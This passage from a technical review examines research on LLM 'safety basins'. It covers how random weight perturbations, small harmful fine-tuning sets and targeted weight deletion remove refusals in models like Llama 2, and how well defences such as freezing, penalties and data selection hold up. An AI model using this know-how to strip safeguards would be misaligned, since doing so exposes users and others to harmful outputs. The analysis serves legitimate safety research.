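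Nor is the high ASR outside the basin all gibberish. Peng and colleagues measured the perplexity of Llama 2's responses to 80 ordinary prompts. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. It stayed low except where α was beyond 0.4 in either direction. So some of the models outside the basin are fluent and willing to help with harmful requests, while the ones furthest out are simply broken. Five sample points along one random line show both kinds:

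| α | Simple arithmetic problem | Request for a tutorial on computer viruses |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Gibberish | Gibberish |
| −0.25 | Correct answer | Fluent instructions |
| 0 | Correct answer | Refusal |
| 0.25 | Complains that the question is unclear | Refusal |
| 0.5 | Gibberish | Gibberish |

At −0.25 the model had stopped refusing but could still do the sum, while at +0.25 it still refused but had trouble with the sum. The reverse of a random direction is just as random, so these are two random moves of the same length that did different damage. Two prompts on one line can't show which kind of damage is more common, but they do show that a basin has no single width, because a model's refusal of a given request can fail at different distances in different directions.

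Part of the steepness probably comes from how the test scores responses. A model that always picks the most probable token will open with a refusal whether that opening has a probability of 99% or 51%, so its ASR will not change until a compliant opening becomes more probable. If most of the 80 requests switch at about the same distance, a gradual change in probability produces a sudden jump in ASR. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found flat-bottomed basins on pass-or-fail benchmarks but smooth curves when the benchmark used the probabilities themselves. They doubt that the cut-off fully explains the basins, because inside a basin the model often rewords its response substantially and still gets the answer right. For refusals, though, a flat ASR could hide a steady fall in the probability of refusing.

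The floor is also flat only for plain requests. JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreak prompts, contains six that other researchers had used successfully against this Llama 2 model. Peng and colleagues got four of them to work, an ASR of 67%. When they moved the weights slightly, the ASR on these prompts fell sharply, so some of the moved models were safer than the original. This is probably because the people who made the prompts had tuned them to one exact set of weights. Adding a little noise to the weights before each response would be an easy defence, but Peng and colleagues point out that an attacker could tune prompts against several moved copies at once.

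### What VISAGE measures

VISAGE, the score that Peng and colleagues use to compare models, stands for "volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation". Its formula is

VISAGE = average of [S_max − S(α)], subject to S < S_max

The average is over values of α drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, and S_max is the worst possible score, an ASR of 100. The quantity in brackets is the safety margin, which is 100 for a model that refuses every request and 0 for one that refuses none. The two-dimensional version averages over the map in the same way.

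| Model | VISAGE, one dimension | VISAGE, two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 90.40 | 77.83 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 85.32 | 73.26 |
| Mistral (7B) | 82.04 | 68.87 |
| Vicuna (7B) | 77.37 | 64.45 |

Both versions rank the models identically, so Peng and colleagues used the one-dimensional score from then on because it needs less computation, averaging it over three random directions. They chose three after trying eight on Llama 2 and finding that the average changed little after the third. They did not report the same check for the other models, so small gaps between scores deserve some caution. Vicuna's score also differs between two of their tables (77.37 and 73.26), by about as much as neighbouring models in the ranking differ.

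The condition S < S_max may only restate that the margin is never negative, in which case the average covers the whole range from −0.5 to 0.5. Or it may mean that every point where the model refuses nothing should be left out. Some invented basins show how much the result depends on which reading is used. In every row except the third, the ASR is 0 at the centre and reaches 100 at the edge.

| Basin | Average over the whole range | Average without fully unsafe points |
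|---|---|---|
| Vertical walls at ±0.1 | 20 | 100 |
| Vertical walls at ±0.3 | 60 | 100 |
| Vertical walls at ±0.1, but outside them the model still refuses 1 request in 80 | 21 | 21 |
| Flat to ±0.1, then sloping walls to ±0.2 | 30 | 75 |
| Flat to ±0.3, then sloping walls to ±0.4 | 70 | 87.5 |

When the score is averaged over the whole range, a basin three times as wide scores three times as high. When the fully unsafe points are left out, narrow and wide basins with vertical walls both score a perfect 100, because only points on the floor count. Width then affects the score only when the walls slope, because sloping walls make up a smaller part of a wide basin than of a narrow one.

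In the third row, the model refuses one request in 80 outside the basin, which makes it slightly safer. The score excludes fully unsafe points, so this one refusal brings all the points outside the basin back into the average, and the score drops from 100 to 21. A score calculated this way can therefore change sharply because of a single response.

It isn't clear from the instructions Peng and colleagues published with their code which version they used, but the scores are strong evidence that they excluded the points where the model produces gibberish. Llama 2 produces gibberish at the ends of the range and loses its fluency beyond 0.4, and the phrase-matcher counts gibberish as a successful attack. If everything beyond 0.4 has an ASR of 100, a fifth of the range adds nothing to the score, and the average over the whole range can't exceed 80 even if no attack succeeds within 0.4. The published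 score is 85.32. The gap is larger in two dimensions, where points within 0.4 of the centre make up only half of the map. The maximum there would be about 50, and the published score is 73.26.

VISAGE is therefore best read as a measure of depth, meaning how safe the models with moved weights are on average before they fail completely. Peng and colleagues, who invented it, call it the "average depth of the safety basin" when presenting the work, and they list width among the measures they leave to others.

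Later researchers have often read the VISAGE score as the size of the basin. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports scores of 56.1 and 21.1 for one Qwen model after two kinds of fine-tuning, and interprets the higher score as safety under a wider range of changes. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, say VISAGE quantifies the basin's volume, but they keep the condition S < S_max in the formula. They measure more thoroughly than the original work, using 100 random directions per model. However, they choose the range of α separately for each model, so their scores of 78.5 for a Qwen model and 67.7 for a Llama 3.1 model don't show that the Qwen model's basin is larger.

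VISAGE is based on ASR, and neither measure distinguishes a model that refuses everything from one that refuses only harmful prompts. Peng and colleagues note that Llama 2 tends to refuse even some harmless prompts.

### Where a basin ends

Peng and colleagues identified basins by looking at plots, which leaves open exactly where the edge lies. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, wrote down a formal definition. A model's safety basin consists of the pairs (α, β) for which

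S(θ + αd̂₁ + βd̂₂) ≤ S_threshold, with |α| ≤ ε₁ and |β| ≤ ε₂

where d̂₁ and d̂₂ are random directions. The threshold is the highest ASR that still counts as safe, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the largest moves allowed. This makes it plain that any statement about width depends on a threshold somebody chose. With vertical walls the choice hardly matters, because an ASR of 10 and an ASR of 50 occur at almost the same distance. With sloping walls it matters a good deal. The definition also doesn't say how to find ε₁ and ε₂. The natural choice is the largest values at which the whole rectangle stays under the threshold, since any safe model has a basin if the rectangle is small enough.

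Bach and colleagues define the basin as a region of the full weight space, made up of every safe point connected to the original model. The connecting path can wind, so the basin may include models that a straight line from the original model can't reach without crossing unsafe points. Random-direction tests follow only straight lines, so they can find a point where the basin ends in one direction but can't map its full extent.

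Chen and colleagues define the basin by an average score instead of by lines and edges. They add independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, and say that a model has a σ-basin on a benchmark if its average score under this noise is at most τ below its original score. The tolerance τ serves as the threshold. This version is easy to estimate, because it needs only an average over noisy copies, and it applies to any benchmark. But an average can hide a minority of bad directions. If one noisy copy in twenty lost all its refusals and the rest lost none, the average would fall by only 5%.

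These papers also measure distance in different units, so their basin widths can't be compared without converting them first. Peng and colleagues measure distance relative to each layer's norm, Yang and colleagues scale the whole direction to a length of 1, and Chen and colleagues use the size of the change to each weight. In a model with 7 billion weights, all of typical size 0.02, the same move would be α = 0.1 for Peng and colleagues, σ = 0.002 for Chen and colleagues, and α of roughly 167 for Yang and colleagues.

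### Why the scale of the weights matters

A deeper problem is that two models can behave identically and still have different widths. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) describes this problem for neural networks in general. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by some factor and dividing the weights in the next layer by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged, because the two changes cancel, but it can change the result of most measures of flatness.

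The smallest example is a network with two layers of one weight each, whose output is w₂ × w₁ × input. In version A, both weights are 1. In version B, w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1. Both versions return their input unchanged, but adding 0.1 to w₂ raises version A's output by 10% and doubles version B's. If the network counts as working while its output is within 50% of the correct value, w₂ can move by 0.5 in version A but only 0.05 in version B. The basin looks ten times narrower along that axis in version B, even though the two original networks behave identically.

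In chat models such as Llama 2, each MLP also contains a pair of matrices that can be rescaled in this way without changing any of the model's responses. A measurement that doesn't adjust for the scale of the weights could therefore make a model's safety look robust or fragile only because of how training divided the scale between the two matrices.

Layer normalisation handles this case. At α = 0.1, w₂ rises by a tenth of its value, an increase of 0.1 in version A and 0.01 in version B, and the output rises by 10% in both. This is a good reason to use Peng and colleagues' units rather than plain noise when comparing models.

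Scaling the noise by one norm per layer, as Peng and colleagues do, is only a partial remedy, because individual units within a layer can also be rescaled. Multiplying the weights into one unit by 100 and dividing the weights out of it by 100 doesn't change what the network computes. But it increases the first layer's norm, so every other unit in that layer receives more noise. Fan and colleagues scale their noise by filter norms, which are usually calculated separately for the weights into each unit, and this removes that problem too. It isn't clear how much the difference matters for real chat models, whose units may not vary that much in scale.

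Fan and colleagues measure the basin's volume instead of its width. For each random direction, they find the distance r from the trained network to the edge of the basin. For a network with n weights, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ over these directions. In the two-weight example, rescaling stretches the basin along one axis and squeezes it by the same factor along the other, so the area stays the same. Volume can therefore be more stable than width under rescaling, though it stays exactly the same only if the two layers have the same number of weights.

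The drawback is that volume is very sensitive to width when n is large. A basin that is 1% wider in every direction has 1.01ⁿ times the volume, and for 7 billion weights that factor has about 30 million digits. The direction with the largest r also dominates the average, so a small basin can look huge if one sampled direction happens to run along a flat valley. Fan and colleagues worked with small networks, mostly image classifiers, and compared only the relative sizes of basins. For a chat model, the word "volumetric" in VISAGE's name is misleading, because an average along a few lines does not measure volume.

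Their results also count against treating a wide basin as a mark of good training. They compared image classifiers trained on little data with classifiers trained on more, judging all of them by their errors on the small dataset. The classifiers trained on little data had much larger basins but performed far worse on new images. This experiment tested image recognition, not refusal.

### The directions that random moves miss

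A small random sample of directions can support a claim about most directions, even in a space with billions of dimensions, because the calculation doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. If more than a tenth of all directions were bad, the chance of drawing 44 good ones in a row would be less than 1%, so such a run supports the claim that at least nine-tenths are good. By the same standard, three good directions support only the claim that more than a fifth are good, and eight support the claim that more than half are.

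Chen and colleagues ran a much larger test of this kind on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model. They concluded with 99% confidence that over 90% of directions leave its AdvBench score exactly unchanged. They also saw nearly identical curves along different random directions, which suggests that small samples are more informative than the arithmetic alone implies. The noise level they give for the result, σ = 0.01, is less trustworthy, because in their raw scores for the same model, safety stays steady only up to 0.001 and the coding score is already zero at 0.006.

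Tests of random directions don't show how much damage the worst direction can do. Chen and colleagues searched for that direction by adjusting it step by step to do as much damage as possible, while keeping its length equal to that of a random one. At the smallest distance they tried, the models had already failed completely on every benchmark, including safety. A random move would almost never find such a direction, because it is nearly at right angles to any particular one. With 7 billion weights, the cosine between a random direction and a given harmful one is typically about 0.00001, so a random move of length 100 takes the model only about 0.001 along the harmful direction.

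Deleting weights also moves a model through weight space. If the 2.41% of weights that Wei and colleagues deleted to end Llama 2's refusals are of typical size, deleting them moves the model by √0.0241, or about 0.16, of the length of its weight vector. That distance is well within the range that Peng and colleagues tested, so the deletions differed from random noise in direction, not size.

Yang and colleagues argue that safety varies systematically with the direction in which the weights move. They define the alignment direction as the aligned model's weights minus the unaligned model's, and compare it with the direction in which harmful fine-tuning moves the model. In their plots, Llama 2 stays safe over a long stretch of the alignment direction but fails quickly along the harmful one. They call this a narrow safety basin. Its definition matches that of the ordinary basin, except that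 these two directions replace the random ones and the safe distance along the alignment direction, ε₁, must be much larger than the safe distance along the harmful one, ε₂. Moving far enough backwards along the alignment direction still leads to the unaligned model, which doesn't refuse.

Their evidence that the harmful direction lies at an unusual angle to the alignment direction is weaker. They report an average cosine of 0.0006 between the two, compared with 0.0085 for random directions, and infer that harmful updates are unusually close to a right angle. But two random directions across all 7 billion weights should have a cosine near 0.00001, far below either figure, so the random baseline must reflect something about how they computed it. The difference in how far the model can move before it fails is the stronger finding, and it means that the basin's width along random directions is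 a poor guide to how much fine-tuning a model's refusals can withstand.

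## Fine-tuning as movement out of the basin

Fine-tuning on ten examples can end a model's refusals, yet the same model keeps refusing after a moderate random change to all its weights. The refusals survive because, in a space of n dimensions, only about 1/√n of a random change's length lies along any particular harmful direction. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is about 1/84,000.

Suppose a model's weight vector is about 1,670 units long, and refusals fail after the weights move 10 units in the direction that fine-tuning takes. A random move would typically need to be 840,000 units long, 500 times the length of the weight vector, to go 10 units in that direction, and it would wreck the model long before reaching that length.

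The result changes if there are many dangerous directions. About √(k/n) of a random step's length lies within a space of k directions. With a million dangerous directions, that share rises to 1.2%, and a random move of a tenth of the weight vector's length shifts the weights 2 units within the space of those directions. A basin that is wide in random directions is therefore evidence only that the directions in which a short move breaks safety make up a small part of weight space.

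Each step of fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss on the training examples fastest, rather than in a random direction. If those examples are answers to harmful requests, the model moves towards answering such requests. This is gentler than the search by Chen and colleagues, who looked for the most damaging direction and destroyed every ability at once. Fine-tuning rewards fluent answers, so it can end refusals while the model still writes well.

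### Ten harmful examples, or a hundred mixed with safe ones

Peng and colleagues trained all the weights of two chat models on small sets of harmful examples from earlier research. They then sent each model all 520 AdvBench requests and recorded the attack success rate (ASR).

| Model | Before | 10 harmful | 50 harmful | 100 harmful | 100 harmful and 100 safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% | 0.2% |
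| Vicuna (7B) | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% | 1.3% |

The paper presents the table as evidence that VISAGE, its average safety margin under random changes to the weights, measures the risk of fine-tuning in advance. Llama 2 has the higher VISAGE score and the lower attack success rate (ASR) after every harmful run. This is weak evidence because the table covers only two models, both lose nearly all their refusals, and their ordinary ASR before fine-tuning already ranks them the same way.

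The mixed run in the last column used twice as many examples and twice as many passes through them, so the model had four times as much training as in the run on 100 harmful examples alone. It probably moved at least as far but kept refusing, so the direction of the movement seems to matter more than the amount.

Peng and colleagues traced the model's path by saving a copy after each pass through the training data and projecting the copies onto the straight line from the aligned model to the fully fine-tuned one. A random line would have shown almost none of this movement. In the harmful run, each pass took Llama 2 further from its starting point until it left the basin. They also drew a map with one axis pointing towards the harmful model and the other based on the direction of the mixed model. On this map, the mixed model stayed on the safe floor of the basin.

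Saying that the mixed run stayed in the basin partly restates that its model still refuses, because any model that refuses is in a safe region by definition. The map also shows that the models between the original and the final one are safe, so both are in the same safe region rather than in separate ones.

### How near the exit is

The map is scaled to the distance between the models, so it doesn't give the distance to the exit in the units used for the random basin, but we can estimate a rough upper limit on how far fine-tuning moves the model. AdamW, the training algorithm in these runs, changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. Suppose that rate is 0.00002, a common setting, and the model sees ten examples five times, one per step. After these 50 steps, no weight has moved by more than about 0.001, which is 5% of a typical weight of 0.02. The whole model has moved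 by at most about 5% of its length, and by less if each step covers several examples.

Llama 2 still refused to write a tutorial on computer viruses after its weights were moved in a random direction by 25% of the weight vector's length, but it complied after a move of the same size in the opposite direction. On these assumptions, fine-tuning can leave the basin by moving the weights at most a fifth as far as that one safe random move.

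Yang and colleagues come closest to measuring the distance directly. Their "effective perturbation length" is meant to be the furthest a model can move in a given direction before it stops being safe. They measured it along the alignment direction (from the unaligned model to the aligned one) and along the direction of harmful fine-tuning.

| Direction | Llama 2 (7B) | Qwen 2 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) |
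|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.1287 | 0.6594 | 0.3069 |
| Harmful fine-tuning | 0.0099 | 0.0149 | 0.0046 |

The models tolerate between 13 and 67 times as much movement along the alignment direction as along the harmful one. If the figures are fractions of each layer's length, as in the original basin plots, Llama 2 fails after moving about 1% of that length in the harmful direction, which is under the 5% ceiling. However, the units are uncertain, and the published formula has its inequality reversed, so read literally it selects unsafe models. The table also has no row for random directions, which is needed here to compare how far the same model can move in a random direction and in the harmful direction before it fails.

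### Does freezing the right weights help?

If refusals depend on a small set of weights, an obvious defence is to freeze those weights during fine-tuning, so that only the others change. Wei and colleagues tried this on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model. They ranked its weights by safety score, froze the highest-scoring share and trained the rest on a few harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

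| Weights frozen | ASR, 10 examples | ASR, 50 examples | ASR, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing two thirds of the model's weights more than halved the damage from fine-tuning on ten examples, but had almost no effect with fifty. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning opens alternative pathways around the original safety mechanism. The unfrozen third contains more than 2 billion weights, which leaves plenty of room for such a pathway.

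Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, concluded more hopefully that freezing parts of a model can reduce the harm fine-tuning does to its safety. They sorted whole units (rows and columns of the matrices), rather than single weights, by what removing them damaged. In Llama 2, about 1.3% of units mattered only for safety, and about 71% mattered for both safety and ordinary ability. Freezing the first group and the most important 6% of the second cut the attack success rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca from 5.3% to 3.0%. Freezing both groups entirely, about 72% of the model, cut it to 2.1%.

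That is almost the same share of the model as in the other experiment. Both teams also used AdvBench requests and a phrase-matching judge, so their results can be compared. The last column gives the share of the rise in ASR that freezing prevented at the largest amount of freezing in each study.

| Study and model | Training data | ASR, nothing frozen | ASR, frozen | Rise prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
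| Wei and colleagues, Llama 2 | 10 Alpaca examples | 53% | 23% | 57% |
| Wei and colleagues, Llama 2 | 50 Alpaca examples | 91% | 85% | 7% |
| Li and Kim, Llama 2 | Alpaca | 5.3% | 2.1% | 63% |
| Li and Kim, Llama 2 | Dolly | 11.9% | 2.9% | 77% |
| Li and Kim, Llama 3 | Alpaca | 14.2% | 11.0% | 26% |
| Li and Kim, Llama 3 | Dolly | 61.2% | 40.6% | 35% |

(Dolly is a public set of 15,000 instructions with answers written by people. In Llama 3, the freezing covered only the first 12 layers.)

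For Llama 2, the two studies largely agree about freezing. It prevents more than half of the damage when the damage is mild or moderate, but very little when fine-tuning has almost eliminated refusals. The studies differ greatly on how much damage ordinary fine-tuning does. With nothing frozen, a hundred Alpaca examples raised Llama 2's ASR to 94% in one study, while training on Alpaca raised it to only 5.3% in the other. The choice of judge can't explain a gap that large, so the cause is presumably the training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes.

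Li and Kim trained the frozen models for twice as many passes, until they fitted the new data at least as well as the unfrozen ones, so weaker learning alone does not explain why freezing looked beneficial. Other judges also rated responses as less harmful after freezing. On HEx-PHI, a list of 330 harmful instructions, GPT-4 rated 16.1% of responses as highly harmful after ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca and 4.5% after the heaviest freezing.

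The best result for freezing weights comes from Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*. They estimated how strongly each weight affects the safety of a model's responses, then trained only the 10% with the smallest effect and froze the rest. They compared this with training a random 10%. They trained on 4,000 examples of a narrow task, using each example once. In the rows below, the task is sorting news articles by topic and the model is the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.

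| | Before | Random 10% trained | Least safety-relevant 10% trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR on HarmBench | 15.0% | 25.4% | 15.8% |
| ASR on WildJailbreak | 30.5% | 46.8% | 32.4% |
| Accuracy on the news task | 78.0% | 89.8% | 90.5% |

HarmBench is a standard list of harmful requests, and WildJailbreak disguises such requests with tricks collected from real users. The random comparison holds the number of trainable weights fixed. Freezing a random 90% of a model's weights still let the attack success rate on HarmBench rise by 10 points, so most of the protection came from the choice of which weights to freeze. Results were similar for mathematics and medical questions, and for two Qwen models.

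In this study, GPT-4o graded the harm in each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning full compliance, counted as a successful attack. This is stricter than phrase-matching, which would also count a half-hearted answer. Responses graded 3 or 4 could therefore have become more common without adding to the small rise of 0.8 points, although the same judge readily detected damage in the random comparison.

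The three studies used different training material and training lengths, and none combined freezing with training on harmful examples. Their results support the claim that freezing well-chosen weights protects against accidental loss of refusals during moderate, harmless fine-tuning. Someone who has the model's weights and wants to remove the refusals can unfreeze the frozen ones.

Even freezing every weight does not guarantee that a model will keep refusing harmful requests. Li and Kim compared ordinary fine-tuning with prefix tuning, which leaves every weight unchanged and instead trains extra vectors for the attention layers to use. Training on Dolly raised the share of highly harmful responses from 0.3% to 18.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 26.5% with prefix tuning. The prefix-tuned model refused less often even though the weights that had produced its refusals were unchanged, which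 is good evidence for a bypass, at least in that setting.

### Using the basin to guide fine-tuning

Several newer methods let every weight move but try to control where the model goes. Yang and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss:

loss = task loss + λ × ‖ΔW⊥‖²

Here ΔW⊥ is the part of the weight change at right angles to the alignment direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant to let the model move along the long axis of the narrow basin while stopping it from climbing the steep sides.

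They tested the method by fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, a set share of them harmful, and used a judge model to measure the proportion of unsafe responses to new harmful requests. For Llama 2 on the news task, with a tenth of the examples harmful, the penalty reduced that proportion from 17.6% to 4.0% at the same task accuracy. With a fifth harmful, the proportion fell from 46.8% to 6.0%, and accuracy dropped by one point. For Llama 3, it fell from 73.6% to 15.2%. Llama 2 gave more unsafe responses when fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, where the penalty reduced the proportion from 56.0% to 14.4%.

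The penalty clearly works, but perhaps simply because it discourages almost any movement of the weights. If the alignment direction is a single direction among billions, almost any update is nearly at right angles to it. Yang and colleagues put the cosine for harmful updates at about 0.0006, which leaves more than 99.9999% of an update's squared length in the penalised part. When they penalised movement along the alignment direction instead, unsafe responses stayed common however strong the penalty was, which fits this explanation, since hardly any of the update would lie there. A plain penalty on distance from the aligned model would test it. The closest method they compared is Lisa, which limits drift along with other changes to training. It did worse, at 16.8% on the news task with a tenth of the examples harmful.

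*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* describes a repair to make after fine-tuning. The update is

Δθ = H⁻¹ × gradient of the loss on harmful text

The gradient gives the direction that reduces the probability of harmful text fastest. H measures how sharply the loss on ordinary text curves in each direction, and multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H favours directions in which ordinary ability barely changes. H has a row and a column for every weight, so the method only approximates it, and only for the weights of a LoRA adapter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a kind of fine-tuning that uses little compute and trains a small low-rank addition to chosen matrices.

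| Model | Harmful responses before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on Dolly | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.4% | 25.5% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.0% | 24.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% |

The repair did little harm to performance on the original task and even raised Llama 3.1's score on school mathematics from 72.4% to 76.5%. It was much less complete when the researchers started each of Llama 3.1's responses with four words or word fragments that were not a refusal. The repaired model then complied 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% without the repair and 47.4% before any fine-tuning.

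The method depends on the claim that fine-tuning displaces safety behaviour without erasing it. The ease of the repair and the prefix-tuning result support this claim better than the correlation between losses on individual harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning. In Llama 2, that correlation was 0.99, compared with 0.06 for Dolly prompts. But a correlation is unaffected by any shift that is the same for all prompts, and this one stayed near 1 in a model that had begun to answer a fifth of harmful requests. It evidently doesn't reflect the change in behaviour that the repair is meant to reverse.

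Bach and colleagues select the training data and leave the training procedure unchanged. For each example, they compute the length of its gradient, which measures how strongly that example would change the weights. They keep the 20% of examples whose gradient lengths are closest to the median. In a first test on Dolly, they compare this selection with the 20% with the longest gradients and with a random 20%.

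| Model | ASR before | Hardest-pulling fifth | Random fifth | Middle fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 2.1% | 18.4% | 12.7% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 3.2% | 15.1% | 9.8% | 4.9% |

The examples that pulled the model most strongly out of the basin were harmless. Many were classification tasks or questions with very short answers, whereas chat models usually reply at length. Training on them made the model's outputs more like those of its pretrained base model, which would explain why it also became less likely to refuse harmful requests.

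The advantage lasted when the models learned four tasks in a row. Averaged over the four stages, Qwen 2.5's ASR was 36.7% with all the data, 31.1% with a random fifth and 10.2% with the middle fifth. For Llama 3.1 the figures were 44.2%, 31.9% and 18.3%. The random fifth is the fair comparison, since training on less data lowers ASR somewhat by itself. Keeping the examples with the smallest gradients reduced ASR further, to 8.4% and 13.3%, but lowered task performance by one or two points. Computing the gradients increases the compute needed for training by about half.

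Examples with larger gradients might move the model further from its aligned starting point, in which case the selection would be another way of keeping it close. Bach and colleagues argue against this because gradient clipping, which caps the length of each gradient, left Qwen 2.5 at 31.2%. This is a weak test because AdamW, which they also used, already rescales its steps so that their size depends little on the length of the gradient, and clipping may barely have shortened the path. Comparing the final distance from the aligned model across the three selections would be a better test.

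## How the estimates depend on scores, judges and benchmarks

A sparsity fraction of 3% or a VISAGE score of 85 can't be interpreted without knowing the attribution score, harm judge and prompts used to produce it. Changing any of these can change the figure substantially for the same model.

### A score for nudged weights

SNIP and Wanda estimate what happens when a weight goes to zero. The expected safety impact (ESI), which Qi and colleagues also used to decide which weights to freeze during fine-tuning, estimates what happens when a weight moves by a typical amount. It starts from the model's expected safety, S. To compute S, a judge model reads the model's responses to harmful requests and gives each one a probability of being safe, and S is the average. The score for weight θᵢ is

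ESI = |σ(θᵢ) × gradient of S for θᵢ|

ESI uses the gradient of safety rather than of the loss, and σ is the assumed size of the change. Qi and colleagues compute σ as a standard deviation from a single copy of the model. Each weight has only one value in that copy, so σ is presumably the standard deviation across the weights in the same matrix. If so, σ is the same for every weight in a matrix, and ESI ranks those weights by gradient alone.

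Suppose σ is 0.02 in some matrix. Weight A is 0.0001 with a gradient of 5, and weight B is 0.05 with a gradient of 1. SNIP multiplies each weight by its gradient, which gives 0.0005 for A and 0.05 for B, so B ranks far higher. ESI gives 0.1 for A and 0.02 for B, so A ranks first. Deleting A would change almost nothing because A is already close to zero, but shifting A would do more damage than shifting B by the same amount.

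The gradient is hard to compute because the model picks whole tokens, and a tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change which token it picks. Qi and colleagues use a technique called Gumbel-softmax, which replaces each pick with a blend of all possible tokens, weighted heavily towards one. The judge takes these blends as input, so a tiny change in a weight slightly changes the verdict, and a backward pass can run from the verdict through the judge into the model.

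To test the score, they ranked weights using AdvBench requests, added random noise to the top-ranked ones and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on other lists. These are the HarmBench results for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, which started at 15.3%:

| Weights chosen by | 0.1% disturbed | 1% disturbed | 5% disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESI | 42.4% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| SNIP | 28.2% | 37.6% | 47.8% |
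| Wanda | 27.5% | 36.8% | 45.6% |
| Gradient of the loss alone | 26.2% | 32.4% | 40.5% |
| Importance of whole rows and columns | 24.5% | 28.5% | 31.8% |
| Chance | 15.3% | 15.6% | 16.5% |

If safety counts as lost once the ASR exceeds 40%, the estimated fraction of weights is 0.1% or less with ESI, between 1% and 3% with SNIP and Wanda, and between 3% and 5% with the plain gradient. The model, judge and requests are the same throughout. The bottom row is a control, and it shows that disturbing 5% of the weights has very little effect unless they are the right ones.

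The test suits ESI better than its rivals because ESI predicts the effect of changes like noise, while SNIP and Wanda predict the effect of deletion. Qi and colleagues also didn't protect the weights needed for ordinary text, and they didn't report the noisy models' utility. Gibberish can't explain the rise in ASR, though, because their judge counted only full compliance as a success.

In a second test, they started from base models with no explicit safety training and trained only the 1% of weights with the highest ESI scores on refusals. For the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 base model, this cut the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench from 41.2% to 5.2%. Training a random 1% cut it to 32.7%, and training every weight cut it to 4.0%. ESI evidently finds weights that make safety easy to change. But a base model has little refusal behaviour, so a high score can mark weights where training could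 add refusals as well as weights that already produce them.

### Where the weights seem to be

Qi and colleagues added up the scores in each layer to see where safety lies. In ordinary (dense) models, the total was highest in the middle layers, especially in the attention value matrices, which determine what information attention takes from earlier positions. Mixture-of-experts models have many alternative MLPs, called experts, in each layer and send each token through only a few. In these models, the highest scores were in experts in the late layers.

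The deletion studies pointed to MLP matrices instead, but they measured something different. Wei and colleagues found that safety and utility overlap less in MLP matrices, which affects how cleanly one can remove refusals. Overlap doesn't measure how much refusal depends on a matrix, because a matrix could be very important for refusal and equally important for ordinary text. Karamat and Chamon measured sensitivity to deletion, which was highest in the last matrix of each MLP.

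The studies also tested different models. Both deletion studies used Llama 2, whereas the ESI results come from newer models, including Llama 3. In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, four attention heads share each set of value outputs, so each value weight has more influence on everything the model does. That alone could raise the ESI of the value weights. Running all three measurements on one model would show how much they still disagree.

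Selecting larger units doesn't give more stable results. Li and colleagues measured how much SNIP and Wanda selections overlap across ten sets of harmful requests, and ran the same check on a method that selects whole rows and columns. That method's selections overlapped by 48% to 62%, but by only 14% to 19% when they excluded the units also needed for ordinary text. A method that selects entire layers could be reproduced only in part. Its first step gave consistent results, but its second step, which narrows the range of layers based on how often the model refuses harmless requests, did not.

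The overlap can also look more stable than it is. Nine of the ten sets came from one source. When Li and colleagues added these nine to the original set one at a time, the last addition reduced the overlap by only 3.3%. When they added the original set last, the overlap fell by 23.7%.

*NeST* (2026) reports much better agreement. It trains simple classifiers to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones and selects the units that the classifiers rely on. The selections overlapped by 76.8% on average across repeated training runs, and by more than 90% across two harmful datasets for most models. Part of the difference arises because the overlap among ten sets can never exceed the overlap between any two of them. The classifiers also detect information about harm, which a unit can hold without being needed for refusal, as the probing experiment by Wei and colleagues showed.

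### How cut-offs and searches set the fraction

Some published fractions largely reflect how a safety-critical neuron is defined. *SEAL* (2026), a study of mixture-of-experts models, compares each neuron's average activity on harmful and harmless prompts. It calls a neuron safety-critical if the size of the difference is more than two standard deviations above the average size. If the differences were pure noise, spread in a bell curve around zero, about 4.5% of neurons would still meet this threshold. The paper describes safety-critical neurons as a sparse subset of about 3%, but a cut-off like this would select a few percent of neurons in almost any network.

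The 3% estimate from Wei and colleagues has better support, because they deleted the weights and saw refusals disappear, but it is only an upper bound from one search. In that search, deleting more weights did not always raise the ASR. Deleting 2.03% gave a plain ASR of 0.81, while deleting 2.10% with slightly different cut-offs gave 0.70. Picking the best of many settings on the same 100 test prompts also favours settings that happened to do well on those prompts. This could easily explain the order of the settings near the top, but it can't explain a rise from 0 to 0.92.

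Scoring weights one at a time also misses those that matter only after others are removed. *CircuitBreak* (2026) searches for units that matter in combination and reports needing far fewer of them than earlier methods did.

### What each judge counts

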